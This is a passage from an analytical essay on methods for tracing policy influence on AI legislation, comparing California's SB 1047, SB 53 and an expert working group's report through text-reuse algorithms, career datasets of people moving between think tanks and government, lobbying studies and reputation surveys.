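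Software can do part of this comparison. Researchers have used it mostly to find copies of model bills, which are templates that interest groups write for legislators in many states to introduce. One common method is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It scores every pair of positions in two texts:

H(i, j) = max[0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g]

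Here H(i, j) is the score of the best matching passage that ends at word *i* of one text and word *j* of the other. Suppose *s* is 2 if the two words match and −1 if they differ, and *g*, the penalty for skipping a word, is 1. "Publish a safety protocol within 30 days" and "publish a written safety protocol within 60 days" have six matching words, one skipped word and one different word, so they score 12 − 1 − 1 = 10. The score never falls below zero, so a match can begin anywhere, and the program can find a single paragraph copied between two otherwise unrelated bills.

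*The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess et al., 2016) used a search engine to pick likely pairs of documents and an algorithm to compare them. It found 14,137 matches between model legislation and state bills, and 45,405 between pairs of state bills. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, 2019) counted more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years. More than 2,100 of them, about a fifth, became law, but that share means little without the success rate of similar bills that were not copied.

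Copying also reflects agreement. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2020), in *Text as Policy*, found that state bills shared more text when their sponsors had similar ideologies. A model bill may make more difference to a legislator who couldn't have written one. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, found that legislators with fewer resources relied more on templates from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-backed conservative group. California's legislature is full-time and has professional staff, who are likely to put outside advice into their own words when it reaches a bill.

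Shared legal boilerplate produces false matches. SB 53 defines an AI model partly by its ability to "infer from the input it receives" what results to produce. The EU AI Act uses nearly the same words, because both definitions derive from one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A program that compares the texts could wrongly report that California had copied the EU. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing definitions and standard clauses before the comparison, or by giving less weight to wording that appears in many unrelated bills.

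Two documents can also share a phrase that both took from a third. Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to disclose how well they "secure unreleased model weights" against theft from inside or outside the company. SB 53 makes large companies describe how they "secure unreleased model weights" from internal or external parties. The shared wording is evidence that the bill's drafters used the report, but not that the idea came from it, because AI companies had already promised the White House in 2023 to protect "unreleased model weights", including from insiders.

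The software also misses ideas that lawmakers put in their own words. SB 53 lets "a frontier developer or a member of the public" report a critical safety incident. This resembles the experts' advice on mandatory and voluntary reporting, but the two passages share hardly any words.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire independent auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom (2024) objected in the veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could keep up with the technology. But he agreed with the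 bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft on 18 March 2025 and a final report on 17 June.

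Wiener had meanwhile started on a smaller bill, SB 53. By the end of February, it contained protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, both taken from SB 1047. The state Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May. In July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report may have given him "the green light". The Senate approved the final version 29–8 in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

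### Five provisions side by side

The comparison relies partly on two staff analyses. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) describes the 2 September version of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the 5 September version and lists what lawmakers had cut since July.

| Subject | SB 1047 | Working group's final report | SB 53 between July and 2 September | SB 53 as signed |
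|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Redacted safety records open to the public, and state limits on release | Publish safety practices, security practices and test results | Publish a safety protocol and a report on each model | Much the same for large companies, with basic facts from smaller ones |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Independent assessment, and legal protection for outside researchers | Audits from 2030, cut by September | Companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
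| Incidents | Developers report to the Attorney General | Developers must report and users may | Developers must report to the Attorney General and the public may | The same, but reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law | Employees and contractors protected | Only employees who work on safety risks protected |
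| Thresholds | Computing power and training cost, which a state board could update | Avoid company size, don't use computing power alone, and allow for new measures | Computing power and revenue, which the Attorney General could update | Computing power and revenue, with yearly advice to lawmakers on changes |

The working group's influence is most plausible on disclosure. SB 1047 would also have made safety records public, but the later bill had companies describe their precautions instead of having to meet a state standard. Newsom had not asked for that change in his veto message, where he called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties. The experts' emphasis on transparency explains it better, though a senator whose stricter bill had been vetoed might have chosen a milder one anyway.

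Bommasani and colleagues named five areas in which companies should disclose more. SB 53 covers the three closest to SB 1047: safety practices, security and testing before release. It leaves out how companies obtain training data, which another California law partly covers, and how people use the models after release. The group had found disclosure to be worst on use after release, where companies scored 15 percent on average in a transparency index.

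The rules on models that companies use internally before release are the best candidate for a distinctive contribution by the report. After the March draft, the working group revised the report to give internal use more attention. The July version of SB 53 would have required public disclosure of the risks from internal use. The final law instead requires large companies to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their risk assessments, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. SB 1047 would have required safety checks before some internal uses, but not regular reports like these.

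Members of the public can now report incidents too. The working group had also advised starting with a narrow definition, and in September lawmakers limited several categories to incidents that cause actual harm. That fits the advice, but companies also had an interest in a narrow definition.

The whistleblower provisions cannot have come from the report, because they were in the bill before the March draft. At the hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, credited the report only with having "backed up" an existing idea. The working group's final report gave more attention to protecting people who are not employees, but lawmakers removed contractors from the bill in September.

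The law departs furthest from the advice in its thresholds. The group cautioned against deciding coverage by a company's size, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Three business associations quoted the group's warning in a letter asking for changes to the bill. Newsom had also objected to regulating only the largest models, yet he signed a law that does so. Wiener told the committee that he didn't want to burden startups as heavily as Google or Meta, which seems enough to explain why the law departs from the group's advice.

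At the same hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the last amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and others, and brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. The basic disclosures that smaller developers now have to make may be an example. But the loss of audits, protection for contractors and the Attorney General's power to update the thresholds took the bill further from the report. Billen was asking for votes, so he had a reason to emphasize agreement.

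### Other explanations for the law

The strongest rival explanation for SB 53's provisions is the earlier bill SB 1047, which already had the threshold of 10^26 operations, whistleblower protection, incident reports, audits and CalCompute. The Assembly committee's staff linked SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk to the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what earlier technology already posed. In line with that advice, SB 53 excludes harm from information publicly available elsewhere, but SB 1047 had a similar exclusion.

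Companies' existing policies probably explain much of what SB 53 requires them to publish. In its statement of support, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. Those policies made the law easier for companies to accept, but they don't explain why the state made the practices compulsory.

Lobbyists were preparing for a new bill before the working group had written anything. On the day of the veto, CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and predicted work on new standards in 2025. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024) promised to keep working on AI safety legislation, and the last two groups later sponsored SB 53. A new bill was therefore likely even without the report.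 The committee's staff also wrote that lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, which explains the September cuts better than anything in the report.

The committee's staff listed the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and the report as inspirations for SB 53. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. SB 53's threshold did not come from the Act, which sets its threshold for those models at 10^25 operations. The Act may also have influenced SB 53 through the report, because the working group recommended the Act's flexible criteria as an example.

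A US Senate vote could also explain the timing. On 1 July 2025, a week before Wiener added the disclosure duties, senators voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Wiener may have been waiting for that vote as much as for the report. An outline of those duties from his office, dated before the report's March draft, would be strong evidence that they didn't come from the report.

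The report probably did more to get Newsom to sign the law than to shape its wording. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's last bill, so Wiener needed terms the governor would accept, and Newsom could hardly dismiss advice he had requested. Wiener claimed only that SB 53 incorporated "aspects" of the report.

### Why commissioned advice leaves a clearer trail

In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced that it would publish a draft, take comments and produce a final report for the governor and legislature. Investigators therefore know who asked for the advice, who wrote it, when lawmakers could read it and what changed between versions. They may be unable to show that any official even opened an unsolicited think tank paper. Lawmakers also had a reason to cite this report because it came from the governor's own experts. Their citations are good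 evidence that they used it, but some of that use was probably tactical.

The experts could still appear to be the source of an idea that came from someone else. The working group received more than 60 submissions on its draft and summarized them without naming anyone. An advocacy group or company could have changed the report through its submission and then lobbied for the same change in the bill. Some respondents published their submissions, so an investigator could start by checking those for proposals on internal use.

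A government can also commission advice that it expects to like, because it chooses who writes it and what question they answer. In August 2024 Li had argued in *Fortune* that SB 1047 would harm American AI, so Newsom knew that at least one of the working group's leaders shared his doubts. His veto message called for evidence, adaptability and a balance between safety and innovation, and the group's principles stress all three. Where the law matches those principles, the experts may only have repeated what Newsom already wanted. Asking for a report also let him present the veto as a delay rather than a refusal.

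Similar language in a report and in statements about a law is weak evidence for or against the report's influence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement. The working group had also written of providing a "blueprint" for policy beyond California, but politicians often use the word.

It is more useful to look for advice that the person who commissioned the report probably didn't expect. Newsom had asked for rules based on empirical evidence, which could have been a reason to wait. The group replied that evidence includes simulations and historical comparisons, and that governments can act before anyone has observed harm. That made it harder for him to veto a second bill on the same grounds. The group also called independent risk assessment "essential" and supported legal protection for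 outside researchers who test AI models, but Newsom signed a law that requires neither.

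## Tracking people who move between expert organizations and government

Investigators can trace the report's recommendations into SB 53 because both the report and the bill are public. Advice from a researcher who takes a government job may leave no public trace. The move by itself is only a connection between the researcher's old employer and the government, though it also provides access if the new job involved the decision in question. Journalists often treat such a move as proof that the old employer now shapes policy.

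### Building a career dataset

A list of officials who once worked at think tanks is weak evidence of influence, because such officials are easy to find. The investigator should start from the government posts, for example by listing everyone who worked on AI at the National Security Council, the White House science office and BIS from 2021 to 2025, and then find out where each person came from. This list will also include career civil servants, former company employees and people from think tanks that opposed the policy. If 6 of 60 officials came from one university centre, the investigator can ask whether 10 percent is more than its share of qualified candidates. The investigator couldn't calculate that percentage from the centre's own alumni page, which would show the 6 officials but not the total.

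The investigator also has to define a move. One option is to count anyone who enters government within two years of leaving an expert organization or company, or the reverse. Secondments, in which people remain employed by their old organization, should count too. The two-year limit is arbitrary, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with limits of one and five years.

| What to record | Why it matters |
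|---|---|
| Start and end dates of every post | Nobody can have shaped a decision that officials made before they arrived |
| Every employer, not just the best known | A famous former employer may be several jobs back |
| Whether the person could decide, draft or only advise | A junior fellow has much less chance of changing a rule than a senior director |
| Who paid the salary, and whether anyone reimbursed them | The employer that issues the pay may not bear the cost |
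| The next job | A company may hire an official who dealt with its business |

Senator Cruz got two of these details wrong in a letter to the Commerce Department dated 1 July 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He called Paul Christiano the head of the government's AI Safety Institute and a former team leader at OpenAI. Christiano was the institute's head of AI safety, a post below its director, and had run a research nonprofit for about three years after leaving OpenAI.

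Published biographies cover some people better than others. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, identified about 37,000 US lobbyists but found only about 14,000 of them in a professional directory. Those in the directory tended to have more experience. Think tank websites probably have the same bias, since they tend to list current staff and successful alumni.

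### Three accounts of the same move

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains technology specialists and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. One of its fellows worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the best chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes the connection, but Banks's office did not answer a question about the fellow's part in the bill.

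The fellow may have brought the idea into the office. Banks may instead have picked someone who already agreed with him. Or the fellow may have supplied only technical skill, such as knowing how to define an advanced chip.

| Account | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|
| The person carried the organization's ideas | The office took up a distinctive proposal only after the person arrived, and the organization had made it earlier |
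| The office chose someone who already agreed | The office held the position before hiring, and the person held it before joining the organization |
| The person supplied only skill | The office's aims stayed the same but its work became faster or more precise, including on policies the organization disliked |

The second account looks strong for Banks, who had sat on the House's select committee on China before he entered the Senate. But Horizon could still have made a difference if no one else in the office could write the bill. The right comparison is with whoever would have done the work otherwise, possibly another fellow with similar views. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so an investigator would need interviews or leaked drafts to learn more.

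Disagreements between a person and a former employer are especially informative. The CSET researchers who joined the White House worked on chip controls that went beyond what CSET had published, which is hard to explain if they were simply carrying out its plan. Explaining one appointment can also require explaining an earlier one. Jason Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague, which suggests that he chose someone he already trusted. But Matheny had come from CSET too, so the investigator also has to ask why Biden's team chose him.

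### Lobbyists who lose their senator

The best causal studies of such moves concern lobbyists. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) studies people who went from working for a member of Congress to joining a lobbying firm. These former staffers bring in more money than other lobbyists, but they might just be more able. The paper therefore looks at what happened when the former boss left Congress, which removed an important contact without changing the lobbyist's ability or knowledge.

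They matched lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 with employment records and estimated:

log(Rᵢₜ) = αᵢ + βPᵢₜ + θXᵢₜ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

R is the revenue of lobbyist *i* in half-year *t*, and P is the number of that lobbyist's former bosses still in Congress. α controls for the lobbyist's permanent traits, such as talent, and X controls for experience. The γ terms control for changes that affect all lobbyists with ties to the same party and chamber, such as a party losing its majority. β is then the value of having one former boss still in Congress, and ε is the unexplained part of revenue.

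In all, 88 lobbyists had a former boss leave the Senate, and 145 had one leave the House. Revenue fell by an average of 24 percent when a senator left, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former staffer. Revenue here means the value of the contracts the lobbyist worked on, not personal pay. The estimated effect for House members was much smaller and might have been zero.

The timing makes a causal reading convincing. Lobbyists' revenue showed no clear trend before their senator left, dropped in the following half-year and was still about 20 percent lower three years later. If weak lobbyists had simply worked for weak senators, their revenue should have been falling before the senator left. The losses were also concentrated among lobbyists whose senator had the most power. Lobbyists lost 36 percent of their revenue if their senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31 percent if the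 senator had sat on Appropriations, but those whose senator sat on neither showed no clear loss.

### Contacts against expertise

Bertrand and colleagues studied what clients pay for across the whole lobbying industry. They treated a lobbyist's personal campaign contributions to a politician as a sign of a tie between the two. This rough measure picked up about 40 percent of the pairs in which the lobbyist had once worked for the politician.

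They measured expertise by how concentrated a lobbyist's work was:

HHI = Σᵢ (Vᵢ / V)²

Vᵢ is the value of the lobbyist's work on issue *i*, and V is the value of all their work. Someone who works only on health scores 1, while someone who divides their time equally among four issues scores 0.25. The average score was 0.34. The score measures specialization rather than expertise, since a person can work on one subject for years without knowing much about it.

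Lobbyists tended to follow their contacts. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists with ties to that politician became more likely to work on defence. Expertise also mattered. Specialists were more likely than others to have ties to politicians of the opposite party, which suggests that politicians will listen to an opponent who knows the subject. Clients paid more for both contacts and expertise, though the premium for contacts was more consistent. Lobbyists also earned more when their party held power, whereas specialists did not earn more when their issue became prominent.

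### What carries over to think tanks

These studies measure what clients paid, and a client may pay for a meeting that changes nothing. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clients got anything in return. Most of the lobbyists' contacts also came from earlier jobs in government, so they were selling access to old bosses. The complaints in AI policy are about people who move the other way, such as a think tank researcher who joins the White House and can write the policy. The percentages therefore don't apply to think tanks.

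Contacts probably do lose their value when officials leave office. If a think tank gets meetings because its alumni hold office, it should get fewer after they leave. An investigator could count meetings in official calendars or invitations to testify before and after each departure. January 2025 is a poor test because Biden's appointees left together and policy changed at the same time. Departures in the middle of a presidency, such as Matheny's in June 2022, are better tests, but there are few of them, and each official may have left for reasons connected with the policy.

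The finding about committees suggests another test. Suppose an official moves from chip policy to biosecurity. If the official's former think tank then starts getting biosecurity meetings without having worked on the subject before, that would point to contacts as the reason. If chip officials keep consulting the think tank's chip specialists after the move, expertise is the better explanation.

### Officials on loan

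The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, and some nonprofits. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, by the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, an assignment can last up to two years, and the borrowing agency can extend it by two more. The borrowing agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, as negotiated with the home employer. Borrowed staff can lead projects but can't give federal employees their annual ratings.

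GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* reported in 1989 that since 1975 federal agencies had used the Act mainly to bring in college and university personnel.

Federal conflict-of-interest law bars borrowed staff from taking part in a matter in which they or their home organization have a financial interest. This would restrict an employee of a chip company, but a think tank can badly want a policy that it has no financial stake in. OPM's summary of the rule doesn't mention a home organization's donors.

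Nobody has a complete list of assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Since 1997, agencies have not had to send their agreements to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) concluded that OPM did not know how often agencies used the Act, and OPM disagreed with a recommendation to collect complete data. At the four agencies GAO examined, borrowed staff made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce. The Defense Department reported 64 participants in fiscal 2020, but Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) noted that the department couldn't account for some of its components.

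Each assignment requires a written agreement that states the post, dates, goals and division of costs. An investigator can request these agreements from executive agencies one by one.

### The Buchanan documents

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published details from such records about Buchanan's White House appointment. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. The reimbursement weakens any suggestion that CSET's main donor, Open Philanthropy, was paying for a White House adviser.

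Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship and followed all legal and ethics rules. He added that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. This is a good answer to the charge of impropriety, but it doesn't settle whether he brought CSET's ideas into government, since he could have done so while following every rule.

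The article also notes that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and that Anthropic later supported chip controls. The dates count against the strongest version of this story. CSET published its first proposals for restricting chipmaking equipment in 2019 and 2020, before Anthropic existed. Anthropic sent its letter urging the government to keep the controls in 2025, after Trump returned to office and more than two years after the main rule. Moskovitz has since transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

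The article seems to confuse two rules. It credits Buchanan with helping to restrict chip sales to China and then states that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". The administration said it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule, but the October 2022 controls on China stayed in force with amendments. A researcher who copied this into a dataset would wrongly record Buchanan's best-known policy as cancelled.

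### Cruz's letters on borrowed staff

Cruz had raised the same issue two years earlier. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. Cruz noted that Biden's AI order required more than 100 actions, and that by April 2024 agencies had met every 180-day deadline after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. He suggested that borrowed staff might have done the rest of the work.

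His own letter to Commerce mentions other possibilities, including agencies pausing projects or giving existing employees extra duties. Borrowed staff were also a tiny share of the workforce at the agencies GAO studied, though GAO looked at different agencies in earlier years. A small group could still have mattered if its members drafted the important provisions.

Cruz then argued that large AI companies were influencing policy from inside the government. His main examples were fellows whose salaries came from Moskovitz or former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) also reported that technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the administration. But a rich person's philanthropy is not the same as a company, so to support his claim Cruz would have needed evidence that the fellows favoured particular firms.

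His requests were better than his argument, because they covered most of what a career dataset needs. He asked Commerce to name everyone working there under the Act or similar programmes, to give each person's title, office and AI-related work, and to provide a copy of each written agreement. He was also right that agencies don't have to report these assignments centrally.

### The Horizon fellowship

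Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows in 2022. By early 2026, more than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Placements last up to two years, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) put the number of fellows and alumni at over 100 by July.

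Many of the placements were in offices that mattered for AI policy. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found fellows in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Others were at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

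The placements span both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others at the Commerce Department and the White House. RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation have also taken Horizon fellows.

Horizon's funding is less balanced. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. The couple's share may be higher, because the $30.1 million may include money from Open Philanthropy and from funds that pass on other people's donations.

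Horizon has rules meant to keep its donors from shaping policy. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). It takes no policy positions. Fellows and hosts choose each other and decide what the fellow will work on. Zwetsloot also denied that Horizon screens applicants for their beliefs about AI risk.

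Some evidence counts against that denial for the first cohort. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Some later fellows have published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI. The first cohort may therefore have leaned towards its funder's concerns without every fellow sharing them.

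Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argues that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. This conflict-of-interest objection could be right even if the fellows changed nothing. The offices that hosted fellows have mostly played down the fellows' role. Heinrich's spokesperson told Bordelon that the fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said that the fellow there specialized in biosecurity and did little on AI. The offices have a reason to say this, because senators don't want to appear to have outsourced a bill.

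Some hosts hire their fellows after the fellowship ends. The Senate Commerce Committee gave its fellow a full-time job while Democrats held the majority and Cruz was the senior Republican. OPM discourages agencies from offering permanent posts to people on loan under the Personnel Act, but one of Horizon's aims is to help fellows move permanently into public service. Press reports describe congressional fellows as covered by the Act too, but OPM's rules are written for federal agencies, and Congress has its own ethics rules. An investigator should therefore record the legal basis for each placement.

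A fair test of the fellows' effect would compare host offices with offices that wanted a fellow but lost their chosen candidate to another host. Both groups wanted technical help, so the comparison removes some of the effect of hosts choosing people who agree with them. Suppose 6 of 15 hosts later introduced a bill on AI chips and 3 of the other 15 offices did. If fellows had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the hosts' favor about 21 percent of the time. With so few congressional placements, only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

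Counting placements also misses people who receive training without changing jobs. The think tank GovAI brought in 30 full-time fellows over two cohorts, and it also runs a part-time programme for people already working in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks (GovAI 2026). The programme might affect how those people see AI, but they would not appear in a list of job moves.

### From government to AI companies

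Moves from government to AI companies raise the suspicion that officials favoured a future employer. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, criticized Clifford, who helped design British AI policy under both Conservative and Labour governments, for joining Anthropic in September. The former prime minister Rishi Sunak advises Anthropic and Microsoft. In the United States, Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in June 2026.

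The strongest point in Darling's opinion piece concerns access rather than past favours. Clifford first planned to remain chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, and to step back only from matters involving Anthropic. Darling objected that Clifford would have seen confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Clifford then announced that he would leave the post in six months, and said nobody had asked him to.

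A job offer can't have influenced decisions made before anyone had thought of the job, so the useful date is the first conversation about it rather than the first day at work. Employers rarely disclose when that conversation took place. It is suspicious if an official's decisions became friendlier to the company during the negotiations or shortly before the first conversation, when the official may have been hoping for an offer. If the decisions had been equally friendly for years, the company may have hired someone who already agreed with it.

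The timing of a hire can also suggest the company's motive. If it wants contacts, it should prefer people whose friends are still in office, as lobbyists' clients do. Sunak was an odd choice by that standard because his party had been out of power for over a year when Anthropic hired him, though a former prime minister still has contacts abroad. Clifford had worked with the government then in office, so contacts are a more plausible motive in his case.

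Judging by his earlier career, Ball's move to OpenAI looks more like agreement with the company than a reward for his government work. Before he joined the White House in 2025, he was a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank at George Mason University, and had publicly opposed California's SB 1047, as OpenAI had. The Action Plan's preference for light regulation matched views he had already published, and he joined OpenAI about eleven months after the plan came out. A dataset that recorded only his last two jobs would make the move look much more like a reward.

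## Using reputation surveys and organizations' own impact claims

Career records can show that a former think tank researcher worked in a government office, but not whether anyone there took the researcher's advice. Asking the people who were present measures how much influence they attribute to the researcher.

### Choosing whom to ask

Rich's *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004) draws on a survey of congressional staff and journalists and on 135 interviews with people at think tanks, their funders and policymaking bodies. Respondents rated think tanks' influence and credibility separately, which is worth copying because an ideological think tank can be influential without anyone believing it is neutral. Rich argued that many newer think tanks had damaged officials' trust in experts by pursuing publicity aggressively.

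People in different jobs see different parts of a decision. A congressional aide knows who briefed the office and a journalist knows who returns calls, but neither is likely to know which paper an engineer at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) read while working out a limit on chip performance. *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* (2019) makes a similar point about technical subjects, and relies instead on a survey of more than 150 Washington policy analysts. Analysts know the subject better, but some work for the organizations they would be asked to judge.

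Fame also affects survey answers. In 1997, the year of Rich's ratings, the media cited Brookings (2,296 citations) and the Heritage Foundation (1,813) more than any other think tanks, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Study Finds Conservative Think Tanks Prevalent in 1997* (1998). Journalists who rated those two were partly judging their own coverage. Media coverage doesn't closely track expertise. In early 2002 Rich found 12 references in the *Washington Post* to four think tanks' work on welfare reform, and 2 to four universities with well-known welfare scholars.

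Suppose 80 percent of respondents have heard of a large think tank, and 25 percent of those consider it influential. Only 10 percent have heard of a small institute that works on chips, but 90 percent of those consider it influential. Then 20 percent of all respondents would name the think tank as influential and 9 percent would name the institute, even though a much larger share of the people who know the institute consider it influential. A better survey would first ask which organizations each person had dealt with, and then ask about a particular decision.

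Survey respondents also tend to answer general questions favorably. In the Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* (2019), 81 percent of congressional staff rated think tank reports an effective form of advocacy, but even the lowest-rated of the 13 techniques in the survey, social media posts, got 57 percent.

Gregory Allen called Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) one of the two most influential outside institutions on chip controls. This peer rating of a single organization deserves some weight, because Allen works for another think tank and had little reason to flatter CSET. But it covers everything people associate with CSET, including its former staff in the White House, so it can't be read as a rating of CSET's research.

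### Rankings and profile indexes

The best-known ranking of think tanks was the Global Go To index, which the Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program (TTCSP) at the University of Pennsylvania produced until the program closed in 2021. TTCSP's *2015 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report* describes a panel of more than 1,900 peer institutions and experts from the media, universities, donors and governments. No panellist could know more than a few of the thousands of candidates well. On Think Tanks objected that the ranking "confuses visibility with influence", and TTCSP itself advised using the index alongside other measures.

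Clark (2013), in *Cato Tops New CGD Index of Think Tank Profile*, presented an alternative from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank. Julia Clark and David Roodman counted social media followers, web traffic, incoming links, media mentions and scholarly citations, then averaged five scores:

score = 5 × (organization's figure / group average)

The Cato Institute came third of 18 American think tanks on this index but 14th in the Pennsylvania ranking. The two rankings differed even on narrower questions, such as which think tanks used the media best.

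Rankings based on counts are more transparent than rankings based on polls, but they still measure attention. In the Center for Global Development's *Measuring Think Tank Performance* (2015), Heritage ranked second with a score of 14.5, more than half of which came from its 2.25 million social media followers. Without the social media column, it would score 8.7 and fall behind the Pew Research Center. RAND tied for sixth in total but ranked last per dollar spent, while the Center for a New American Security ranked last in total and fifth per dollar. Much of RAND's $275 million budget was for research that government clients had ordered, and a client can act on a study that never appears in the news.

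Clark and Roodman acknowledged a conflict of interest because their employer, CGD, was in the index. Six months later, CGD's president publicized its second place among development think tanks in a post called *Bragging by the President* (2013).

### Three measures of the same organizations

Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, compared self-ratings, reputation and preference attainment (how often an organization got what it asked for) among organizations active in Swiss energy policy. They invited 680 organizations to a survey and got usable answers from 312. To measure preference attainment, they compared the organizations' answers to 44 questions in two public consultations with the bills parliament passed.

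| Measure | How it worked | Typical result | Change with each step up a seven-step scale of political budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Organizations rated their own influence from 1 to 6 | Average of 2.8 | Up 0.23 points |
| Reputation | Organizations listed others they considered influential | More than half got no mentions, and one got 118 | About 57 percent more mentions, among those likely to get any |
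| Preference attainment | Researchers matched consultation answers to final bills | Matched 61 percent of the time | Odds of a match about 5 percent lower |

Self-ratings and reputation agreed modestly. Reputation and preference attainment showed no common trend, and self-ratings tracked preference attainment only among organizations that rated themselves very highly. Oeri and colleagues concluded that which organizations look influential depends strongly on the measure, though they found the agreement between self-ratings and reputation reassuring.

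That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because organizations may judge themselves and each other by the same visible signs, such as size and access to parliament. They did seem to overlook some of their peers' less visible work. Membership of official groups that draft legislation explained part of the link between budget and self-rating, but little of the link between budget and reputation.

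The lower success of organizations with large political budgets is also uncertain. It disappeared when the researchers measured total budget or the number of political staff instead. They suggest that the first drafts of the bills may already have reflected what rich organizations wanted, so that parliament could only remove provisions those organizations favored. If so, preference attainment missed influence that the organizations and their peers knew about.

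### How think tanks measure themselves

Bressan and Hoxtell (2023), in *Whose Bright Idea Was That?*, interviewed representatives of 16 think tanks, including Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment, for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. None claimed to have a measurement system that was useful across the board, and most doubted the value of at least some of the figures they collected. Only one think tank had ever commissioned an outside evaluation, and it had done so once.

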